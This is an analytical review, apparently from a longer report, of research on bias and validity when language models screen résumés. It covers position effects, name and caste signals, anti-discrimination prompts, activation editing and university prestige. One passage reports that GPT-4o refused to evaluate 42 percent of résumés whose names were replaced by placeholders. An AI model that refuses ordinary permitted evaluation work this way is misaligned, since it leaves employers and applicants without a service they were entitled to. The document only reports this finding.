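Position bias may reflect a model's indifference between two candidates rather than a misjudgment of them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that when models are forced to choose between options they value equally, they express indifference by choosing according to position. The result is still arbitrary for the rejected applicant, and if an employer lists candidates alphabetically, the same people will keep losing. Indifference can't explain every case, because *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that order can lead a model to choose a strictly inferior option. It also found that position bias is typically stronger than gender bias.

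Some models decline to choose if the prompt lets them. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties when their five models ranked four applications at a time. The models tied every group of applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name or in the applicant's hobbies. When the applications differed in quality, being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial or ethnic group. In an older test, *On Psychology of AI* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused to choose between two candidates described by the same adjectives in a different order.

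An employer can follow the recommendation in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) to run every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, declare a tie or send the case to a person.

### Two tests of a correct choice

Nobody knows which of two CVs in the gender experiment was better, so the experiment can't show whether the models chose well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues solved this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) by building pairs of résumés with a known ranking.

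They measured two things. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. Let $P(c,c')$ be the model's answer for candidates $c$ and $c'$, with $\bot$ for an abstention. Let $S$ be the set of unequal pairs, each with a better candidate $c^+$ and a worse one $c^-$, and $E$ the set of equal pairs. Then

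$$\text{criterion validity}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(c^+,c^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[P(c^+,c^-)=c^+\big],$$

$$\text{discriminant validity}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c_A,c_B)\in E}\mathbb{1}\big[P(c_A,c_B)=\bot\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An audit needs both measures, because a model that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity and a criterion validity of zero.

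Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology and sales jobs, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. They used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications and to write a base résumé that met only the requirements. They made worse candidates by removing one to three required qualifications, and better ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. For an equal pair, they reworded the base résumé and gave the two versions different names, or awards and memberships that indicated race and gender. They built 6,809 pairs and instructed each model to answer "first" or "second", or "ABSTAIN" if the candidates were equally qualified.

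The table averages the published figures over the two models that wrote the résumés. The fourth column estimates how often a model was right when it chose a candidate, based on the criterion validity and the published breakdown of errors. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Criterion validity, one difference | Criterion validity, average | Right when it chose | Abstained on equal pairs |
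|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | over 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.93 | over 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.90 | 98% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 99% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 80% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 97% | 96% |

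Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average criterion validity of 0.96. Llama 3.3 70B seems worse than a coin toss when the résumés differ in one qualification, but it mostly abstained and rarely chose the worse candidate. Only Llama 3.1 8B often chose the worse candidate. Whether an abstention harms anyone depends on what the employer does next. A recruiter who reads both résumés can correct it, but if software rejects both candidates, the better one loses a chance.

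Abstention also depends on the wording of the prompt. A rewritten prompt with the same meaning raised Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on equal pairs from 37 to 89 percent and lowered its criterion validity for software engineers from 0.96 to 0.69. Another rewording reduced Claude Sonnet 4's abstention rate from 95 to 72 percent.

Criterion validity was 0.09 lower on average for real software engineers' résumés from Reddit that were edited in the same way, mainly because the models abstained more often.

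### Which of two equals gets chosen

When a model picks one of two equally qualified candidates, the cause may be the candidate's name, the rewording of the résumés, or the order in which they appear. Only a difference in selection rates between groups is evidence that names affected the choices.

When names were the only signal, the groups differed very little. The models chose White men in 10 percent of comparisons, White women and Black men in 11 percent, and Black women in 12 percent. With awards and memberships added, they chose White men in 14 percent and the other groups in 22 to 25 percent. However, some of these additions look odd. A White man might have an award from a "European Men's Professional Association", and a model could mark him down because the organisation seems strange or exclusionary.

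When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models generally chose White men least often, though GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly the same rate. The gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German. Like earlier teams, the researchers suspect that post-training caused the gaps, but they didn't test this.

A model that abstains on almost every pair of equally qualified candidates can rarely favor one candidate over the other. For nurse practitioner jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 98 percent of comparisons between a Black and a White candidate. GPT-4o-mini abstained in 38 percent, chose the Black candidate in 42 percent, and chose the White candidate in 21 percent.

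The corresponding figures for software engineers are unreliable because, for all nine models, the rates for Black and White candidates are identical to those for men and women. This looks like a copying error, perhaps because the letter W stands for women in one table and White in the other. These figures seem to be the basis for Castleman and colleagues' finding that models which may abstain choose White software engineers more often than Black ones.

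### Are more qualifications always better?

Criterion validity assumes that a candidate with all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more is always the better choice. This is hard to dispute in principle, but a line on a résumé isn't always a real qualification. In one test pair, the supposedly better candidate's résumé added only that she was "driven by a technical curiosity and passion" for new internet technologies. Six of nine models abstained, and the test counted each abstention as an error. A recruiter could reasonably have abstained too, since anyone can write such a sentence.

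In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained. But the job asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the candidate who listed no education may also have qualified.

The method of adding qualifications can also remove others. Castleman and colleagues told the model that wrote the résumés to keep the length about the same. In their example of a better-qualified product manager, a line about automation replaces one about managing suppliers' contracts and budgets, and a computer science degree replaces one in business administration, so an employer could prefer the original résumé.

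Human experts also doubted some rankings of this kind. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built résumés by the same method and asked specialists in each field to compare the versions. In 20.4 percent of 186 judgments, the specialists called the versions equal or preferred the one meant to be worse, even though the researchers had highlighted the changes. If a fifth of the intended rankings are debatable, a criterion validity of 0.96 partly measures agreement with the test's designers.

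Most real choices are also harder than those in the test, because each candidate has something the other lacks. The test doesn't define a right answer for these choices, so a model could score perfectly and still choose inconsistently, picking Ann over Ben, Ben over Carla and Carla over Ann.

### Six answer formats and Indian surnames

Roy and colleagues tested how much the answer format changes a model's judgment. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery, and gave them to four open models. The formats were a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés with ties allowed, and a ranking of four.

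The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a model's average judgment fell when a résumé lost one required qualification.

| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Removing qualifications from a résumé usually did not change the yes-or-no answers. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the 0-to-100 scale, because it counts any drop in the average score, however small. Even if a lost qualification made no difference, random variation could lower the average score in about half of the jobs, but it would hardly ever change a yes-or-no answer.

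In direct comparisons, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models chose it less than half the time when it came first. This doesn't show that the weaker résumé then won more often, as Roy and colleagues conclude, because some of the other answers may have been ties. Most models in the gender experiment favoured the first position, so an employer can't assume which position a model will favour.

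To test whether names affect scores, the researchers made 80 versions of each résumé and had the models score them from 0 to 100. Some had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups that India's constitution protects, and others had comparison surnames. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Individual scores sometimes differed widely. The researchers picked out three examples, all from résumés with qualifications removed. The cut-off in the table is the score that best reproduces each model's yes-or-no decisions.

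| Model and job | Protected-group surname | Comparison surname | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, software engineer | Pooja Nadar, 55 | Pooja Duraisamy, 78 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopaedic surgeon | Rahul Damor, 30 | Rahul Tiwari, 70 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior lawyer | Sneha Yadav, 78 | Sneha Jha, 55 | 56 |

In the first and third examples, one candidate would make the shortlist and the other would not. The 40-point gap in the second example does not affect the shortlist, because both candidates fall short. With the original résumés, the two names in each example received the same score, so names may matter more when a candidate is borderline.

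These examples are weak evidence of caste bias. Eighty versions of a résumé make 3,160 pairs, so a search for the widest gaps will find large ones even if caste has no effect. The labels are also doubtful, because Yadav and Nadar are mainly surnames of communities that India classes as Other Backward Classes, a separate category.

A parallel test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For example, its median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's summary of "little or no bias in any of the LLMs" doesn't fit this model's results.

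Strong associations in a model can have little effect on its scores. When Roy and colleagues asked the four models to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8 to 11 percent of the surnames were from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, who make up about 29 percent of the population. Almost none of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women.

The researchers tested names only by having models score each résumé separately. The earlier models had also treated men and women almost equally in that format. The effect of surnames on a choice between two similar candidates remains untested.

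## Realistic job details and attempts to remove the effect of names

A language model that treats groups almost equally in a short, generic prompt may stop doing so when the prompt describes a real employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates after they added company details or told the models to be selective. The gaps favoured Black candidates and women, as did those Gao and colleagues found in most models released since 2024.

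Karvonen and Marks also removed most of the gap by editing the models' internal calculations. Two simpler remedies are to delete names from résumés and to let a fixed rule make the decision.

### Adding a company to the prompt

The experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and four open models. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) The researchers took up to 120 real information technology résumés from the collection Veldanda and colleagues used. They changed the name, pronouns and e-mail address to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate.

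The bare prompt named no company. In the realistic prompt, the researchers added that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was hiring for mid-level information technology jobs, and pasted in a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the results when the models answered only yes or no. A positive gap means the models favoured Black candidates or women.

| Model | Accepted, bare | Race gap, bare | Accepted, Meta | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, Meta |
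|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o was not even-handed to begin with, since it already favoured women by 3.8 points in the bare prompt.

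The company details also made every model stricter, which explains part of the change. A model that accepts 95 percent of candidates has few borderline cases, so a name can rarely change the outcome. Suppose a model's opinions of candidates follow a bell curve and a Black name raises the opinion by a small amount $\delta$, measured in standard deviations. The race gap is then roughly

$$\text{gap}\approx\varphi(z)\,\delta,$$

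where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at the cut-off. For Mistral, the height is 0.21 when the model accepts 87 percent and 0.39 when it accepts 40 percent. Stricter selection alone would therefore increase its gap from 1.9 to about 3.5 points, far less than the measured 11.6. Either the name counted for more in the realistic prompt, or the candidates seemed more alike.

Gemini's gap nearly disappeared when it accepted most candidates. With the Meta details, it accepted 49 percent of candidates and had a gap of 8.4 points. When the researchers asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, it accepted 87 percent, and the gap fell to 0.2 points. When they added that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, it accepted 47 percent, and the gap rose to about 7 points. Karvonen and Marks write that reasoning eliminated the bias until they added the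 selective instruction, but reasoning also made the model much more lenient. GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.8 points with reasoning.

Strict selection also makes a small gap in percentage points more serious. With the selective instruction and one of the anti-discrimination instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 percent of Black candidates and 6.3 percent of White candidates. The gap is 6.3 percentage points, but White candidates were accepted at half the rate of Black candidates, which is an impact ratio of 0.5.

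Meta's careers page praises diversity, which could have caused the preference. The researchers deleted the passages about diversity and found gaps of similar size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and from Palantir, a data analysis company. None of the prompts listed the job's duties or required skills, so even the realistic version was less detailed than an ordinary job advertisement.

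The consistent direction may come from post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, using profiles that stated each candidate's race and gender. The advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold. The weight on qualifications also grew, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5, because the earlier versions hardly responded to anything in the profiles. Most of the increase in the preference therefore matches a general rise in sensitivity.

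### Telling the model not to discriminate

Each of Karvonen and Marks's prompts included one of four anti-discrimination instructions, and the figures in the table are averages over the four. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a three-paragraph statement of fair hiring principles.

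None of the four instructions reliably prevented the gaps. With the Meta details, the average race gap over the seven models was 7.7 points with the first instruction, 6.4 with the second, 7.0 with the third and 8.5 with the fourth. The gap was largest with the fourth even though that instruction includes an explicit warning against favouring candidates of any race. The most effective instruction also depended on the model. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points with the second instruction and 14.9 with the third, while Gemini's was 10.8 with the second and 5.4 with the third.

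The researchers never ran the prompts without an instruction, so they can't say how much the instructions reduced the gaps, if at all.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compares scores with and without an instruction to disregard name and gender completely. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each résumé 12 men's and 12 women's names, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher than those with men's names without the instruction, and 0.137 points higher with it.

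The difference between the two figures is not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the instruction's effect runs from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction could have removed at most about 40 percent of the gap. For Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women was slightly larger with the instruction than without it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and another might work better.

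A model's stated reasons don't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams and wrote that the skills from her military and government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because of his military and government background. Some of the 63 decisions might have changed on a rerun with the same name, but the race and gender gaps in this test were 10 to 11 points, too large and one-sided for chance to explain.

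### Finding and neutralising race and gender inside the model

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it recalculates in each layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Moving an activation along the gender direction, for example, makes the model treat the text as more about a man or more about a woman.

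Karvonen and Marks used this to remove the influence of race and gender. They repeated the following steps in every layer.

1. They ran the model on invented decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters, in versions that described people of different races and genders. For each trait they averaged the activations of the two groups, which gives two vectors, $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each entry by its usual variation, so that a few entries with large swings would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length 1. This is the direction $u$.
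3. They calculated how far each group's average extends along $u$ and took the midpoint, $b=\tfrac12(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$.
4. When the model later read a real résumé, they moved every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

They made this correction for race and gender together, at every token.

This invented example uses two numbers per activation and omits the division in step 2. Let the averages be (5, 2) for Black candidates and (1, −1) for White candidates. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $u$ = (0.8, 0.6). The averages extend 5.2 and 0.2 along $u$, and their midpoint is 2.7.

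Suppose a résumé produces the activation (3, 4) under a Black name and (0.6, 2.2) under a White one. The first extends 4.8 along $u$ and moves back by 2.1, while the second extends 1.8 and moves forward by 0.9. Both end up at (1.32, 2.74), so the later calculations give the same result for both. Differences at right angles to $u$, such as those that represent experience or skills, don't change.

The midpoint keeps activations within their usual range. Setting the value to zero would be simpler, and in early trials it worked for Mistral and Gemma-2, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

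### The remaining gap and the cost

The researchers could edit only the four open models, because companies such as OpenAI don't give customers access to a model's activations. The table shows the gaps with the Meta details before and after the edit, and the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Race gap | After | Gender gap | After | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
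| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.48 |

The edit also worked with the General Motors text and the selective instruction, reducing race gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to less than 1. This is good evidence that the method works beyond the texts used to develop it, because the researchers found the directions in short invented scenarios and applied them to real résumés.

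These averages make the gap look slightly smaller than it would be for an employer, who uses one prompt, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out over four prompts. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with the third instruction and favoured men by 3.2 points with the fourth. Each figure comes from only 111 résumés, so part of this variation is probably chance.

The edit also changed how many candidates got an interview. Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48 percent of White candidates and 59 percent of Black ones. If the edit had only removed the effect of race, the new rate should have fallen between those two, but it was 67 percent. Mistral had accepted 34 percent of White candidates and 46 percent of Black ones, and afterwards it accepted 33 percent of both, so the gap closed because it rejected more Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to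 correcting bias, but that explanation doesn't fit either model. They also didn't test whether the edited models still preferred the better-qualified candidates, which matters more to an employer than an exam score.

A model whose decisions are equal across groups may still hold information about race or gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed the gender represented in Llama-2-7B's activations by adding a direction to them. The model then favoured words for the new gender in 92.6 percent of cases, but a separate program could still recover the original gender 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the change. Moving activations to a midpoint is a different operation and may leave less of the original information, but other directions could still carry information about race or gender.

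Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such hidden differences. They found a direction that represents a person's expertise. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along it raised the share of job candidates it accepted from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing the other way lowered the share to 24.8 percent. When the models answered career questions, the user's stated race or gender changed the expertise score in some cases where the answers hardly differed. This could explain why a model looks fair in one prompt and not in another. But they note in the caption to their main figure that the differences by race and gender were not significant, so the evidence is weak.

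The edit removes a university's racial signal but not its prestige. Karvonen and Marks took names and e-mail addresses off the résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. The university was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black (HBCUs), or Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. Before the edit, all four open models favoured the HBCU candidates, by 2.4 to 7.6 points. The edit reduced the gap to about 1 point or less in three models and left Gemma-3 12B favouring the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 2.2 points.

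National rankings usually place Georgetown and Emory above Howard, so a preference for prestige would have hurt the HBCU candidates. Race is the more likely explanation for the original gap, and the success of the edit also suggests this. To neutralise prestige, researchers would have to find a separate direction for it, which Karvonen and Marks did not try to do.

### Removing names from résumés

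Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested a program that replaces every name with a placeholder. In the four models they could compare, the gender gap fell from 0.139 points to 0.004. This was inevitable, because the men's and women's résumés differed only in their names, and replacing those made each pair identical. The more informative finding is that the models gave identical résumés different scores 17 percent of the time, even at temperature zero.

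GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42 percent of the résumés that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety training. A candidate number might avoid these refusals, but the researchers tried only one placeholder.

Real résumés differ in more than names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested whether other details reveal a person's group in Singapore, where most people are of Chinese, Malay or Indian descent. They had a model write a résumé without a name for each of 100 real job advertisements. They made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or White man or woman. For example, one version for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, and one for a Malay woman lists Malay, an art club and henna art.

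The models tested could identify candidates' ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from the details, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. The F1 score combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and a score of 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but not gender. Its score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

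The experiment doesn't show that deleting the languages alone would hide ethnicity. The researchers removed hobbies first and languages last, so they never tested a résumé that lists volunteering at a mosque but no languages.

Eighteen models also compared each version with the original résumé, which had none of these details. For occupations with a balanced workforce, the Chinese versions won 64.8 percent of the time, the White ones 60.8, the Malay ones 59.3 and the Indian ones 58.0. The models tended to choose the résumé with added details whichever group it represented, so only the differences between groups can indicate bias. When the models scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Asking the models for a brief explanation did not reliably reduce the gaps.

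This preference for men is the opposite of what most recent audits with names found, and the résumé details themselves may explain it. A robotics club suggests more technical skill than baking does, so a model could favour it without inferring gender. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for balanced occupations but in only 4 for occupations dominated by women, which suggests that fit with the job mattered.

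Tan and colleagues therefore tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version again won most often. Its lead over the lowest group was 13.3 percentage points with GPT-5-mini but only 0.8 with Mistral Small. They had excluded jobs that required a particular language, but Mandarin can still be useful in a Singaporean office when the advertisement doesn't mention it. The test shows that listing Mandarin helps a résumé, but not how much of the advantage comes from the ethnicity it suggests.

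Removing names still leaves the university on the résumé. The Singaporean study kept the same university in every version of each résumé, so it can't measure the effect of universities. But Karvonen and Marks found the HBCU gap on résumés without names, so a university can reveal race even without a name. An employer could delete the university too, but would lose whatever it indicates about the applicant's education.

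### Letting a fixed rule decide

The last remedy limits the language model to extracting facts from the text. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) presents ICE-Guard, a method for testing and reducing bias in decisions about hiring, loans, medical treatment and seven other areas. The model enters the facts in a form, which for hiring has fields for years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role. A short program then applies a fixed rule to the form, such as giving points for each field and approving anyone with enough points.

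The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when a detail that should be irrelevant changes. The details tested were names and other signs of identity, the prestige of a source or credential, and positive or negative wording. The table shows the flip rates over all ten areas.

| Model | Model decides | Fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
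| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction was 49 percent. GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. The comparison is inexact because the researchers tested about 300 scenarios per model in the first condition and up to 1,500 in the second.

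Much of the reduction may also come from less random variation. When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym, about 5 percent of decisions flipped, which is close to most of the rates in the first column. In hiring, changing signs of identity flipped 2.7 percent of decisions, below that baseline, so there was little measurable bias for the rule to remove. Changing prestige flipped 10.9 percent, or about 12 of 110 decisions. With the fixed rule, no hiring decision flipped for any of the three reasons.

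A rule with a flip rate of zero can still be unfair or inaccurate. Bias can enter through the form, because "fit with the role" is a judgement and the model could rate it lower for some names. A form with only a few broad categories may hide this effect, which may then appear when an employer uses finer ones.

The rule can also favour one group. Suppose it requires five years of work without a break, and 60 percent of the men who apply meet it but only 45 percent of the women, many of whom took time off to care for children. The impact ratio is 0.75. A paired audit would not detect this difference, because the same résumé gets the same result under a man's or a woman's name. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that hiring software can produce unequal results even when it never receives protected traits.

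ICE-Guard is the only one of these remedies whose developers tested it on prestige, but its effect on universities depends on the rule the employer writes. If the education field records only the degree and subject, Harvard and a little-known state university count the same. If the rule gives an extra point for a highly ranked university, it favours prestige in every decision, though anyone who reads the rule can see this and question it.

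## University prestige tested against names and countries

A model that scores MIT graduates above graduates of a small state college may be responding to the university's rank, its location or the kind of student it is known for. The college groups that Iso and colleagues compared differ in more than one of these. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) tried to separate the effects of rank, country and the applicant's name. They found that four models on average scored MIT candidates about 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10 higher than candidates from five less famous universities. Their data do not support their broader conclusions that prestige matters most and that training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name.

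The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or inexpensive. They scored applications from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, six each for graduate scholarships, research scientist jobs, business loans, health research grants and proposals to a development agency. The researchers ran three experiments of 1,440 requests each and kept the candidate's other credentials the same.

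### Every name with every university

All three experiments have a factorial design, in which researchers combine every version of one detail with every version of the others. The first combined three names (John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan) with four universities to make 12 profiles. Four models scored each profile in 30 scenarios, giving 1,440 scores. Each university appears equally often with each name, so a difference between two universities' averages cannot come from the names. But in the experiment by Iso and colleagues, each name seems to have appeared with only one college per résumé.

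| University | Average score | Difference from MIT |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, United States | 7.761 | |
| Universidad de Chile | 7.572 | −0.189 |
| Universidad Nacional de Colombia | 7.583 | −0.178 |
| University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | 7.464 | −0.297 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of 0.297 runs from 0.175 to 0.422. The researchers calculated it with a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary in a new sample. Suppose MIT's lead in five scenarios is 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 points, an average of 0.4. A computer draws five numbers at random from this list and can draw the same entry more than once. It might get 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.6. After drawing 10,000 sets of five, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the averages. The interval is the range of those that remain.

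All four models scored MIT highest and Guayaquil lowest, with gaps of 0.22 to 0.37 points between them. The scores fall unevenly with rank. Nearly two-thirds of the gap lies between MIT and the Universidad de Chile, and the Chilean and Colombian universities are level even though the researchers placed them in different ranking bands.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also report that the models judged candidates from Guayaquil less consistently, based on how widely the scores spread. Claude Haiku's and Llama's scores did spread more widely for these candidates than for John Smith from MIT, but GPT-4o-mini's spread was practically the same for both, and Gemini's was narrower for the Guayaquil candidates. Part of any spread also comes from real differences between the scenarios, so it doesn't measure inconsistency alone.

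### A name effect of up to 0.2 points

Omar Al-Hassan scored 0.094 points higher than John Smith on average, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.204. The researchers treat names as having no effect because the interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.185, their estimate of the effect of prestige. All four models gave John Smith the lowest average score of the three names, which fits the small preferences for minority applicants that several other audits found.

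The interval may also be too wide. Its width suggests that the researchers drew the two names' scores independently, although the scores come in pairs from the same model, scenario and university. If paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$ and each name has $n$ scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Drawing the scores independently assumes that their correlation, $\rho$, is zero. A correlation of about 0.27 would be enough to raise the lower end of the interval above zero. Some correlation is certain, because GPT-4o-mini scored every name almost a point higher than Claude Haiku did. A paired analysis might therefore find a significant name effect in the same data.

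One man's name per origin can't represent a group. John Smith is also often used as a placeholder, which might affect a model's scores. The experiment includes no women's names and no distinctively Black American ones, so it cannot test the name effects that most American audits study.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that names have almost no effect on average scores, though for one model and one main occupation. The researchers, who work at Malt, a freelance marketplace in France, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score invented software developers for invented projects. Their factorial design paired 10,800 profiles with each of 16 project descriptions, all in French, and the model scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times. Compared with European men's names, European women's names changed the average score by 0.002 points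 out of 10 and Arabic men's names by 0.001.

### Prestige against country

The first experiment cannot separate the effect of prestige from that of country, because its only American university is also its most prestigious. The second experiment therefore added Framingham State University, a little-known university in Massachusetts, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), one of the best known in Latin America.

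| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| **High prestige** | MIT, 7.758 | UNAM, 7.525 |
| **Low prestige** | Framingham State, 7.467 | Guayaquil, 7.447 |

The effect of prestige is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

$$\frac{7.758+7.525}{2}-\frac{7.467+7.447}{2}\approx 0.185.$$

The effect of country is the average of the left column minus the average of the right:

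$$\frac{7.758+7.467}{2}-\frac{7.525+7.447}{2}\approx 0.126.$$

Both intervals exclude zero. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige outweighs country by a factor of 1.5, but testing that comparison requires an interval for the difference between the two effects. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels out MIT and Guayaquil and leaves UNAM's average minus Framingham's. That difference is 0.058 points, with an interval from −0.072 to 0.186. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish which effect is larger.

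The gaps behind the two averages are also uneven. The American university leads by 0.233 points between the two prestigious universities, but by only 0.020 between the two obscure ones. The prestigious university leads the obscure one by 0.291 points in the United States and by 0.078 in Latin America. MIT scores well above the other three universities, which are within 0.08 points of each other.

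A special bonus for MIT would produce this pattern even if country had no effect on the models' scores. The researchers describe UNAM as ranking between about 100th and 200th in the world, which puts it in the same band as the Universidad de Chile, and below MIT, on the scale from their first experiment. Almost all of the country effect therefore comes from comparing two universities that differ in prestige as well as country.

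The comparison of MIT with Framingham is the best evidence for an effect of prestige, because both are in Massachusetts. All four models favoured MIT, by 0.21 to 0.40 points. But MIT is one of the most famous universities in the world, and a merely well-regarded one might get no bonus. A better test would use several universities in each cell of the table and match them by rank across countries.

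### Jobs for research scientists

In the hiring scenarios the order of the two effects is reversed.

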